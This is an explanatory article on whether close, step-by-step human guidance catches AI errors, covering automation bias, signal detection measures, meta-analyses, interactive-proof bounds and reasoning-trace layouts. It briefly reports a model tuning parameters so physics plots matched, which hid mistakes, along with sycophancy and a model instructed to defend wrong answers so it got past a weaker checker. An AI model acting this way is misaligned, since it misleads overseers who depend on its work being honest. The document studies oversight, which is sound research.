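# Does close step-by-step human guidance catch AI errors or make them harder to notice?

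## What close guidance is and how its effect is measured

In step-by-step guidance, a person supervises an AI model's intermediate steps, not only its final answer. The person may read the steps, question them, correct them, approve them one at a time, or rate them so that developers can train the model on the ratings. People guide models this way through mathematical derivations, computer programs and medical cases. They also guide agents, which are models that take actions such as editing files or sending messages. Long before language models existed, engineers and psychologists asked whether human supervision of autopilots and chemical plants catches errors.

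Suppose a student works through a ten-step derivation with a chatbot. In step two the model drops a minus sign, which the student notices and the model fixes. In step four the model swaps the order of two integrals and wrongly states that the integrand meets the condition for doing so. Steps five to ten follow correctly from step four, so checking them reveals no error. The student asks about step six, gets a clear explanation and accepts the result. Close guidance has removed one error but left the other, and the student may well trust the result more than if the model had given it without any working.

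*Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a similar case from real research. Schwartz, a physicist, supervised Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in theoretical physics, which took more than 110 drafts and produced a paper in two weeks rather than the usual year. The model adjusted parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the underlying mistakes. After some days of corrections, it found nothing more when asked to double-check, and Schwartz found the remaining mistakes only by investigating further.

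The student's hour fits two competing expectations. One is that closer checking finds more errors, because ten short steps give the person ten places to spot a mistake, and each step is easier to judge than the whole. The other is that involvement makes people more trusting, because every step that checks out makes the next one look safer, and people are slow to doubt a derivation they helped write. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), an interdisciplinary paper, cites evidence for both. Operators have caught errors made by automated systems, but people have also relied on such systems so heavily that they missed wrong or unfair outputs.

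### The forms of guidance

In the lightest form of close guidance, a person reads the model's reasoning trace, the step-by-step text it produces before or alongside its answer, and looks for a step that does not follow. Anyone who knows the condition for swapping integrals could find the false claim in step four this way. But a trace does not necessarily describe how the model reached its answer, so a flawless trace can accompany an answer the model reached another way.

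Questioning brings in new text. If the student asks why the swap is allowed, the model may contradict itself, or it may produce a better-worded defence of the same mistake. Correcting brings in the person's own knowledge, with the risk that the correction is wrong and the model goes along with it. (Models tend to agree with what the user says or seems to want, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy.)

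Approval is a common way to guide AI agents. Before carrying out an action, the agent shows a permission prompt, which the person often answers with a yes or no. A busy user may answer many of these prompts. Rating one step of a derivation as good does not change that derivation, but developers may train on the rating, and later derivations may then contain more similar steps.

### Biases and overreliance

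A person might accept step four for several reasons, and the terms for them are easy to confuse. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, describe automation bias as the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to contrary information. A student whose lecture notes list the condition shows automation bias if they set the notes aside because the model seems sure. Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually been right. A student shows complacency if, after the corrected sign and a good third step, they stop checking and never open the notes, which might contradict the model.

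Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes, whether or not a machine is involved. A student who expects the derivation to end in a familiar formula will check step four less critically because it leads to that formula. Confirmation bias can also compound automation bias, because once the student believes the model's answer, they look for evidence that supports it.

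Overreliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, whatever the reason. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that it is a behaviour and distinguish it from trust, which is a state of mind. Someone short of time, for example, may accept an output without trusting it much. The opposite failure, underreliance, means ignoring outputs that are right.

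Overreliance can be defined broadly, as accepting any incorrect recommendation, or more narrowly, as accepting one when the person would have chosen better alone. The difference matters for novices. A student who accepts an invalid swap of integrals because they never learned the condition for it overrelies only in the broad sense. Their mistake need not come from bias, and advice to stay alert would not help much.

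Overreliance is behaviour, so researchers can measure it by planting errors and counting how many remain in people's finished work. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 participants a quiz, an article to summarise and a trip to plan, with a chatbot whose responses contained plausible misinformation. They measured how much misinformation reached the final submissions and logged clicks, scrolling and keypresses. People with low overreliance tended to read the task carefully at the start and to edit what they pasted. A recurring pattern among those with high overreliance was to hesitate over a response, ask a follow-up question and then adopt the misinformation anyway. Follow-up questions are therefore poor evidence that a user caught an error. Other researchers have since planted errors in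 AI agents' plans.

### Early human factors research

The theory behind these terms comes largely from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described process plants and flight decks where automatic controllers did most of the work and an operator watched. Engineers install a controller because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check its work. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" when the controller works faster and weighs more variables than a person can. The operator then cannot verify in real time that the controller follows its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, using the same human judgement that the engineers thought too weak to make those decisions.

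Vigilance experiments since Mackworth's in 1950 have found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Industrial plants tried to force attention by making operators keep a log, but people can copy figures into a log without taking them in. Permission prompts carry much the same risk, because a user can click through them without reading them.

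Some of the paper's other points also apply to step-by-step guidance. If a person is to follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a pace the person can follow, even where these are not the most efficient. Checking also takes effort. In a 1980 study by Ephrath, a system performed worse with computer aid because the operator made the decisions anyway and had to check the computer as well. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, much as the adjusted parameters hid mistakes in the physics plots. Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed several domains and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

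Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey synthesized the experiments on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not cure it. Automation bias leads people to miss problems because the aid did not flag them (errors of omission) and to follow its wrong recommendations (errors of commission). It affects teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions do not prevent it. They consider attention central to both complacency and automation bias.

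That account gives little reason to expect that a warning label or a second reviewer will be enough. It is unclear how much of it applies to someone who is only reading a derivation, since the classic condition for complacency was handling multiple tasks. Automation bias, at least, does not seem to require multiple tasks. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Recchia and colleagues, found it in single-task settings too.

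### Why overall accuracy misleads

If a model gives 100 yes-or-no answers and 75 are right, a reviewer who accepts them all scores 75 and catches none of the 25 errors. Rejecting an answer switches it to the opposite one, which corrects a wrong answer but spoils a right one. A reviewer who rejects 15 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones therefore also scores 75, but catches 60% of the errors.

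The 60% figure is the error detection rate, the share of the model's wrong outputs that the person identifies as wrong. The errors the person misses are false acceptances. The first reviewer had 25 and the second had 10, but the second also rejected 15 right answers. In a trivia quiz, the 15 extra errors caught and the 15 right answers rejected balance out. The second reviewer's result is probably better when checking drug doses, because a needless second look does far less harm than a wrong dose.

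The error detection rate has a weakness of its own, which is that anyone can reach 100% by rejecting everything. What is missing is discrimination: how well a person tells right outputs from wrong ones, as distinct from how readily they accept outputs in general. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for judgements on noisy evidence, separates the two. It treats each output as giving the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong, and the reviewer rejects when the evidence passes a threshold. If the evidence from right and from wrong outputs follows two normal curves of equal width, then

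d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where H is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer rejects, F is the share of right answers that the reviewer rejects, and z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Discrimination is d′, the distance between the two curves. The threshold is c, and a higher value means that the reviewer needs more evidence before rejecting. The second reviewer has H = 0.60 and F = 0.20, which gives a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about 0.3.

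Suppose the second reviewer can still tell right answers from wrong ones equally well but becomes more reluctant to reject. Because three in four answers are right, overall accuracy peaks at a fairly high threshold for rejection (c of about 1.0). The table gives expected values, along with those for someone who rejects 30 answers at random.

| Reviewer | Right answers accepted (of 75) | Wrong answers rejected (of 25) | Score | Error detection rate |
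|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 75 | 0 | 75 | 0% |
| Rejects 30 at random | 52.5 | 7.5 | 60 | 30% |
| Second reviewer | 60 | 15 | 75 | 60% |
| Same discrimination, slower to reject | 70.5 | 8.1 | 78.6 | 32% |

If this reviewer aimed for the best overall score, they would let through nearly twice as many errors as before. The incentive to accept answers grows as the model improves, because each rejection is then more likely to discard a right answer.

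*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs. The theory is useful for studying step-by-step guidance because a change in procedure can affect either discrimination, which is how well people tell errors from correct outputs, or their overall tendency to reject outputs. A warning that the model often errs might make people reject more of everything, so they would catch more errors with no gain in discrimination. A long, pleasant session might make them accept more of everything.

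### What to compare guidance with

An experiment on guidance also needs a baseline, which can be the person working alone, to test whether the model helps, or the model working alone, to test whether the person helps. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) rank three standards for effective oversight from least to most demanding. Under the first, the person takes over when the system fails. Under the second, the person detects errors and decides whether to override the system. Under the third, synergy, the person intervenes on wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, well enough that the two together outperform either alone.

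Whether combining people with AI appears to help or hurt can depend on the baseline. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses an experiment in which Cabrera and colleagues used one design for several tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%, which is 14 points better than people alone but 4 points worse than the AI. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%, which is better than either alone.

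*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% for physicians with access to a language model and 74% for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model on its own scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Someone who compared only the two groups of physicians would conclude that the model had little to offer.

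A person working with a model can outscore both the person alone and the model alone without judging any of the model's steps. Recchia and colleagues point out that the person can simply answer the questions they know and defer to the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and guesses on the other 60, getting half right, for a score of about 70 alone. The model scores 75 and, if its errors fall evenly, the pair scores 85. The person catches 10 of the model's errors, all on questions they could already answer, and misses all 15 errors on the other 60.

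Recchia and colleagues treat always agreeing with the model as a baseline that any oversight method has to beat. In their first study, the model answered 75% of the questions correctly, so a participant who always agreed with it would score 75%. In consultancy experiments, the model often has to argue for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time, and always agreeing would then score only 50%. A method can look far better against a 50% baseline than against a 75% one.

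None of these baselines isolates the effect of close guidance. A direct test would give two similar groups the same model and the same amount of time, and have one group follow the model through ten steps while the other reviews the finished answer once. The nearest evidence comes from health care. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those who worked in a sequential hand-off. That comparison is about when a person sees the output, so it does not settle how many intermediate steps they should inspect.

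### What the meta-analyses found

The broadest evidence comes from Vaccaro and colleagues, who pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone, and how well the two did together. The effect sizes are Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, corrected for small samples. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

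The results varied widely, depending largely on whether the people or the AI were better at the task alone. The combination gained 0.46 over the better of the two when people outperformed the AI, and lost 0.54 when the AI was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves, which would explain the contrast between the birds and the hotel reviews. If that is right, close guidance by a novice is likely to work poorly, because the novice lacks the knowledge needed to find the false step. Tasks that required a decision showed losses (−0.27), while tasks that required people to create something pointed towards gains (0.19), though that figure was not distinguishable from zero.

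*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer synthesis, found much the same result with generative AI. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Human-AI combinations again outperformed people alone, by 0.53, and again fell short of whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 effect sizes because few experiments had tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. The researchers checked the agents' work on samples of only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two syntheses have almost no studies in common, and their agreement makes it unlikely that the shortfall was limited to older systems.

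These averages are only indirect evidence about step-by-step guidance. They measure performance, which may mean speed or quality as well as accuracy, and a person can lower the average score while still catching some serious errors. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving input from the AI, and in most of the decision tasks both the person and the AI had made a complete decision. In such experiments, people weigh a finished answer against their own, with no intermediate steps to guide.

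The typical experiment also gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that the usual study was a single session of about 30 trials with no practice. Only 10 of the 74 had conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. Humans and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone when people saw the AI's explanations without this feedback (−0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (0.30), although its interval included zero.

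No study in the set varied feedback experimentally, so the pattern is a correlation and may be due to other differences between the studies. It fits Bainbridge's remark that an operator's working knowledge develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness. It may also explain why the 2024 analysis found no overall benefit from explanations. A student whose derivation is returned with the wrong step marked learns something about the model as well as about integrals, but a physicist guiding a model through a new calculation gets no such feedback.

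## What a series of small checks can guarantee

A physicist who gets no feedback cannot learn from experience how many errors their checks miss, but for some tasks they can work out a limit in advance. The method comes from interactive proofs in theoretical computer science, where a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. In the classical theory, the verifier is an algorithm that performs every check perfectly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) replaces the algorithm with a person who makes mistakes and has time for only a limited number of checks.

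### The model

The running example is a conference schedule. A language model outputs a schedule and the claim that it has no conflicts. The claim is true only if the records list each session's speakers and room as available at that time, and no speaker or room has two sessions at once. The organiser may not have time to build a schedule, but can easily compare two entries. If Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and joins a panel at 10:15, the organiser can find the conflict by comparing those two entries.

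The schedule and the original records stay the same throughout the review. Before it starts, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet. In each round, they draw one requirement at random, ask the model for the relevant entries and compare these with the records. If a check fails, they reject the claim and the review ends. They accept the claim once enough checks have passed. If they run out of rounds first, they also reject it, so a rejection does not prove that the schedule has a conflict.

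Three numbers describe how reliable each round is:

- *q* is the most often that a correctly executed check passes a false claim. If one requirement in 50 fails, a random draw misses it 49 times out of 50, so *q* is 0.98.
- *c* is the least often that the person executes a check correctly. An organiser who misreads a start time has executed the check incorrectly.
- *a* is the least often that an honest model answers adequately. Even an honest model may cite the wrong entry for a session that has no conflict.

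The number *q* assumes a perfect checker. With a real one, a false claim is certain to fail a check if the person executes the check correctly and the check, so executed, exposes the problem. The first has a probability of at least *c* and the second of at least 1 − *q*. A false claim therefore fails with a probability of at least *c*(1 − *q*), and passes with a probability of at most

1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

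This is the real false-pass bound. It assumes the worst case, in which every badly executed check passes. With *q* = 0.98 and *c* = 0.95, the bound is 0.981.

An average success rate can't be used as *c*, because *c* has to hold for every check the person might face and every answer the model might give. The student in the earlier example might always miss the invalid swap of integrals in step four but judge the other nine steps of the derivation correctly. Their average is 90%, but their *c* is zero on the only check that could expose the error. The bound is then 1, and they learn nothing from any number of passed checks. A model can also lower *c* by presenting accurate records in a form that is hard to compare.

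### How passed checks add up

The person keeps a running evidence value that starts at 1. Each passed check divides it by the false-pass bound, 1 − *c*(1 − *q*), and a failed check sets it to zero. The person accepts the claim when the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest chance of accepting a false claim that they will tolerate. If δ is 5%, the threshold is 20. If the false-pass bound is one half, each pass doubles the value, so it crosses that threshold on the fifth pass, when it rises from 16 to 32.

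*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains this kind of rule as a bet. A gambler starts with one coin and stakes everything on each check passing, at odds that would be fair or unfavourable if the claim were false. Each pass multiplies their money, and a single fail wipes it out. If the claim is false, the gambler cannot expect to gain, and their chance of ever turning one coin into 20 is at most one in 20 (Ville's inequality).

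Because the guarantee includes the word "ever", the person can watch the evidence build up and stop whenever they like. Ordinary significance tests do not allow this, since a researcher who keeps collecting data until the result looks significant will often find an effect that does not exist. Ramdas and colleagues cite an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

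The probability that a claim is true depends on both its evidence value and how often the model's claims are true in the first place, so an evidence value of 20 does not mean the claim is 95% likely to be true. If 99 schedules in 100 have conflicts, a review with a 5% limit may accept about five bad schedules for every good one.

Zhang and colleagues prove two guarantees. The first, soundness, is that the person accepts a false claim with probability at most δ. This holds for any strategy the model might use, even if the model is dishonest, has unlimited computing power and adapts its answers to every earlier question. The rounds do not have to be independent.

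The second guarantee, completeness, applies when an honest model defends a true claim. If the person needs *n* passed checks to reach the threshold, and *n* fits within the budget, they accept the claim with a probability of at least (*a* × *c*)ⁿ. If *a* and *c* vary between rounds, the bound is the product of *a* × *c* over all the rounds. Each additional check adds another chance that a poor answer or a human mistake will stop the person from accepting a true claim.

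A review can therefore be too short or too long. In one numerical example, a correctly executed check passes a false claim at most 20% of the time, and the person's *c* starts at 0.985 and falls slightly with each round. The targets are to accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones. Reviews of two to eleven checks meet both targets. A single check accepts too many false claims, and twelve checks reject too many true ones.

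### Questions that only clarify

Suppose the organiser asks why the panel starts at 10:15, and the model replies that the panellists wanted to finish before lunch. The model could give this answer whether or not the schedule has a conflict. A false claim would pass this check every time, so *q* and the false-pass bound are both 1, and the evidence value does not change, however clear or convincing the answer is. The exchange uses up a round without bringing the organiser closer to the threshold, though it may help them decide where to look next.

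A pointed follow-up is harder to classify. If the organiser notices Lee's name in two places, comparing the times could expose a conflict. But nobody knows how often such hunches would find a conflict if there were one, so there is no figure to use for *q*. Zhang and colleagues solve this by mixing the two kinds of question. Before each round, the organiser sets the probability of drawing a random requirement instead of following a hunch. The model receives only the question, so it cannot distinguish the two kinds. A hunch that finds a conflict still ends the review, but only the random draws justify the evidence that the organiser gains from each pass.

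That makes each passed check weaker evidence. In the researchers' example, a ten-session schedule has 100 requirements, and the organiser draws at random in an average of one round out of five and has a *c* of 0.9. The organiser would need 1,663 passed checks to bring false acceptance down to 5%. Even if every round were a random draw, the organiser would need 332, but has time for only 20.

### A schedule with 50 requirements

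Suppose a smaller schedule must meet 50 requirements and breaks exactly one. A perfect checker misses the conflict with probability 0.98 on each draw, so it takes *n* = 149 draws to bring the chance of missing it every time, 0.98ⁿ, below 0.05. With *c* = 0.95, the false-pass bound rises to 0.981 per draw and the number of checks to 157. A true claim must pass all 157, so the guaranteed chance of accepting it falls from 1 to 0.95¹⁵⁷, or about 0.0003, even if the model always answers adequately.

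The organiser needs 149 checks for a list of 50 because they draw from the full list each time, so they check many requirements repeatedly before they reach the broken one. Going through the list once would be better here, because the organiser would check the broken requirement exactly once and do that check correctly at least 95% of the time.

| Review | Checks | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
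|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws, perfect checking | 149 | 5% | 100% |
| Random draws, *c* = 0.95 | 157 | 5% | 0.03% |
| Whole list once, *c* = 0.95 | 50 | 5% | 7.7% |

The figures in the last column are lower bounds. The real chance of accepting a true claim may be far higher, depending on the kind of mistakes the organiser makes. An organiser who sometimes ticks a box without looking would accept every true claim, because this mistake never produces a false alarm. One who sometimes misreads a time and sees a clash that isn't there would accept a true claim only about three times in 10,000. Both have a *c* of 0.95, so the guarantee has to cover both. In practice, the second organiser would probably look again before rejecting the schedule, which raises *c* but takes more effort.

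So many checks are needed because a single conflict makes the whole claim false. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies long computations that rely on many human judgements, and presents protocols in which a verifier has to check only a few of them. One condition is that the result is robust, meaning that it stays the same if a small fraction of the judgements are wrong. The schedule claim is not robust. If it were false only when at least a tenth of the requirements failed, 29 passed checks by a perfect checker would be enough, whether the list had 50 requirements or 5,000. Mathematical derivations are often just as fragile, since one invalid step can undo the result.

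Chen and colleagues treat the human judgements as correct by definition, so their guarantees do not cover an organiser who misreads a time.

### Five small checks or one full check

The method works much better when each small check has a good chance of exposing an error anywhere in the answer. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a model is asked for the product of two matrices, **A** and **B**, and gives a matrix **C** as its answer. All three matrices are 20 by 20, and the arithmetic is modulo 101.

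The full check is to multiply **A** by **B** and compare the result with **C**. The small check, which Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977, uses a random column **t** of 20 zeros and ones. The person works out **Bt**, then **A**(**Bt**), and compares this with **Ct**, which takes far less arithmetic than multiplying two matrices. If **C** is right, the two results always agree. If **C** has a wrong entry in, say, its seventh column, then switching the seventh number in **t** between zero and one changes the difference between **A**(**Bt**) and **Ct**. The two results can agree for at most one of those values, so the check catches the error at least half the time, and *q* is 1/2.

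The targets are to accept at most 5% of false claims and reject at most 10% of true ones. The person has the same calculating tool and the same total effort in both designs. The researchers estimate *c* with a formula in which reliability rises with effort and expertise and falls with cognitive load, which is how much the person has to read and keep in mind. They give the full check a load of 0.20 and each small check a load of 0.010 to 0.014.

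With these loads, the person carries out the full check correctly 93.8% of the time. Although the check is exact, human error could let through 6.2% of false claims. Each small check has a *c* of about 0.99, and five of them together meet both targets.

| Design | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least | Meets both targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full check, load 0.20 | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
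| Five small checks | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |
| One full check, load 0.10 | 3.4% | 96.6% | Yes |

The series needs exactly five small checks, because four let through up to 6.5% of false claims and six could reject more than 10% of true ones.

The cognitive loads are assumptions that nobody has measured. If the load of the full check is halved, as in the last row of the table, it meets both targets and accepts more true claims than the small checks do. The example therefore shows that splitting up a review can help, but not that it would help a real person. It also doesn't show that conversation helps, since anyone can run the small checks on a finished answer without asking the model anything.

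### Simulations without people

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations without human participants, in which one model defended an answer and a second model accepted it, rejected it or challenged its weakest point. The set-up comes from *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026). On 198 graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the answers of the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. The answers Haiku accepted without revision were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it in 6% of runs, or 9% when they also told Sonnet that its checker was a smaller model.

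The same pair did badly on 513 harder questions from a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam. Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers and only 25% of its right ones, possibly because it did not know enough to check the difficult claims. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the checker, did better on the same questions. Gemini accepted 37% of the wrong answers and 74% of the right ones. The checker did not draw random requirements or add up evidence towards a threshold in any of these runs, so the results do not test the theorems.

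### When each judge sees one step

William Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation Ought describe an older experiment, with people but no AI, in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). They tested whether a group could judge an argument correctly if each member saw only a small part of it, an approach they call factored evaluation.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false. The expert then built a case for the claim out of subclaims and short quotes from the review, and a second expert added quotes that undermined it. Each judge saw a single step, such as one subclaim with its quotes, and estimated how likely it was to be true. At least four judges rated each step. The researchers combined the judges' ratings and accepted the claim only if every step passed.

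The results cover 49 claims, 24 of them true. Judges who saw a claim with no supporting argument did no better than chance. With the step-by-step arguments, the best settings the researchers could find accepted ten of the true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. But the researchers chose those settings after seeing the data, and the settings were extreme. A step passed if almost the lowest rating any judge gave it was above 23%. Under a more natural rule, with the 25th percentile of the ratings required to be above 50%, the group accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones.

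The combined verdicts were unreliable mainly because judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the outcome depended on how the researchers pooled the ratings. Judges also tended to believe what they read. The average rating for most steps was above 50%, even when the expert had deliberately written a false claim.

Judges accepted some false claims because the evidence against them lay outside the step being checked. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotes called the characters "rich kids" and "brats". Elsewhere the review mentions that one of them is a college graduate, but the judge saw only the quotes. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, this step has a high *q*, because even a careful judge could pass it. In other cases the judge had enough information to reject the step but missed the error. One such claim was that a reviewer was glad a banned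 film's political message was spreading. The argument showed only that the reviewer was glad the film was spreading abroad, and what the reviewer admired was its artistic treatment of history. Missing an unsupported inference like this is a failure of execution, which *c* measures. Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims they accepted.

Ought called the experiment exploratory. Its own staff wrote the claims, and multi-step arguments did not clearly do better than single-step ones.

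Splitting up the work has helped AI checkers that can compare each piece with a full source. *PremiseCheck* (2026) describes a system that breaks a peer reviewer's comment into premises, which a model then checks against the paper under review. On a scale where 50 is chance, four specialised models scored between 50 and 57 when they judged whole comments. When they checked premises instead, they came within one point of what the much more expensive GPT-5.5 scored on whole comments. A fifth model got worse because it rejected many correct premises.

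### What ordinary chat lacks

In an ordinary chat, the claim rarely stays fixed. Schwartz's physics calculation went through more than 110 drafts. When the user finds a mistake, the model revises its answer, and the new answer needs a new review with the evidence value back at 1. The theorems do not limit the total error over many revisions. If a model produces ten wrong versions and each gets an independent review with at most a 5% chance of accepting a wrong answer, the chance of accepting at least one of them can be as high as 40%.

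The model's answers can also influence the checks. The organiser wrote the requirements before the conversation began and picked at random which ones to check. A chat user tends to ask about whatever the last answer brought to mind, and may judge the reply by the model's own reasons. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), AI models judged stronger models' answers to coding and logic problems. The judges were more likely to agree with an answer when the stronger model also argued for it, whether the answer was right or wrong.

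The organiser's other advantage is having records that the model did not write. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such records matter. In the study, 162 people checked answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had an explanation that a language model wrote when asked to justify the answer.

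Overall accuracy was similar, at 85.7% with the article, 83.1% with the paragraphs and 80.8% with the explanation. But people accepted 86.5% of the answers with the explanation, compared with 71.5% with the article and 64.7% with the paragraphs. These figures imply that people caught roughly 74% of the wrong answers with the article, 81% with the paragraphs and only 40% with the explanation. Even with the full article, people judged correctly less often than the 95% assumed for the conference organiser.

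## Reading the model's steps

In the conservation study by Irons and colleagues, people who saw only an explanation had nothing to compare it with. A reasoning trace gives readers more to check because it breaks the answer into steps they could test one at a time. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 produced conflicting results on whether this helps people find errors. Some researchers showed everyone the steps and varied the layout, while others compared people who saw the steps with people who saw only the answer.

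### Errors in school maths

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable results. The study used grade-school maths word problems from the GSM8K benchmark, with solutions of four to seven steps. In one problem, the solver must find the area in square feet of a bathroom 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The room measures 5 feet by 10, so the answer is 50.

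Nine in ten solutions contained a planted error of one of nine types. In the bathroom problem, a solution might multiply 10 by 6 and get 50 (a calculation error), misread 20 tiles as 12 (a wrong value from the context), treat a foot as 10 inches (unit conversion), add the sides instead of multiplying them (a wrong operator) or work out the perimeter (a confused formula). The other types were miscounting, leaving out a step, contradicting an earlier step and inventing a fact.

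In the study, 125 undergraduates at two US universities each checked ten solutions in one of four formats. One was ordinary text, and the other three were interactive: text that appeared one step at a time, lines of pseudo-code with playback buttons, and a graph that linked each quantity to the ones it came from. The interactive formats also kept the problem and a summary of its numbers next to the steps, and gave each quantity its own colour. Participants marked each solution right or wrong and, if they thought it was wrong, named the faulty step.

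| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step located | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The first column of results is weaker evidence than it looks because each person saw nine wrong solutions and only one right one. Anyone who marked everything wrong would have scored 90%, higher than any of the four groups. A format that only made people more suspicious would also have raised the score. Zhou and colleagues chose this ratio because a balanced set covering all nine error types would have needed 18 solutions, and they worried that participants would tire.

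The results for locating the faulty step are more convincing, because a person who calls everything wrong still has to pick one step out of four to seven. Here the graph beat ordinary text by 19 percentage points. The paper gives identical test results for accuracy, location and time, probably through a copying mistake, so the statistics need some caution. But in separate tests, each interactive format also did better than ordinary text on both accuracy and location, while the differences in time were not significant.

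Everyone in this experiment saw the steps, so the experiment shows that layout matters but not whether steps are better than a bare answer. It also can't show which feature helped, because the interactive formats changed several things at once.

More structure does not always help. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six styles, then planted a single error in some of the solutions. In the error-finding task, each of 50 participants looked at one problem solved in all six styles, with an error in some of the solutions.

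| Style of reasoning | False alarms on correct traces | Faulty step located | Favourite of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 12.5% | 60.0% | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 7.7% | 95.5% | 22% |
| Most common answer from several attempts | 12.5% | 73.2% | 0% |
| Plan first, then solution | 19.2% | 57.1% | 26% |
| Series of smaller problems | 20.8% | 90.5% | 22% |
| General template applied to the problem | 17.4% | 52.2% | 14% |

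Plain reasoning did best on both measures. With the most popular style, a plan followed by a solution, people missed the faulty step more than 40% of the time and wrongly saw an error in about one in five correct traces. Participants also disagreed about which step mattered most, whatever the style, so a reader short of time can't count on picking the right step to check.

Each percentage rests on only about 25 judgements, so the difference between 7.7% and 20.8% is about two false alarms versus five. The styles were also not tested on quite the same errors, because on the factual problems the researchers planted errors only in the series of smaller problems and in the template. And because each person saw one problem six times, they could have spotted some errors by comparing versions, which would make all the styles look better than they would in normal use.

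Plain reasoning came first in Lim and colleagues' experiment, while ordinary text came last in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. These results may be compatible, because readers may be helped by separate steps but hindered by added text. Lim and colleagues displayed every style as a list of separate steps, whereas Zhou and colleagues' ordinary text was in paragraphs. Zhou and colleagues' interactive formats also rearranged existing reasoning, while plans and templates add text that the reader has to check.

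An experiment by Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, fits this account. Schröppel designed a trace for readers to check. Each step includes its goal, premises and partial result, so a reader can judge it without looking back. Clicking on a step highlights the earlier steps it depends on. If the reader corrects a step, the model keeps the steps before it and redoes the rest.

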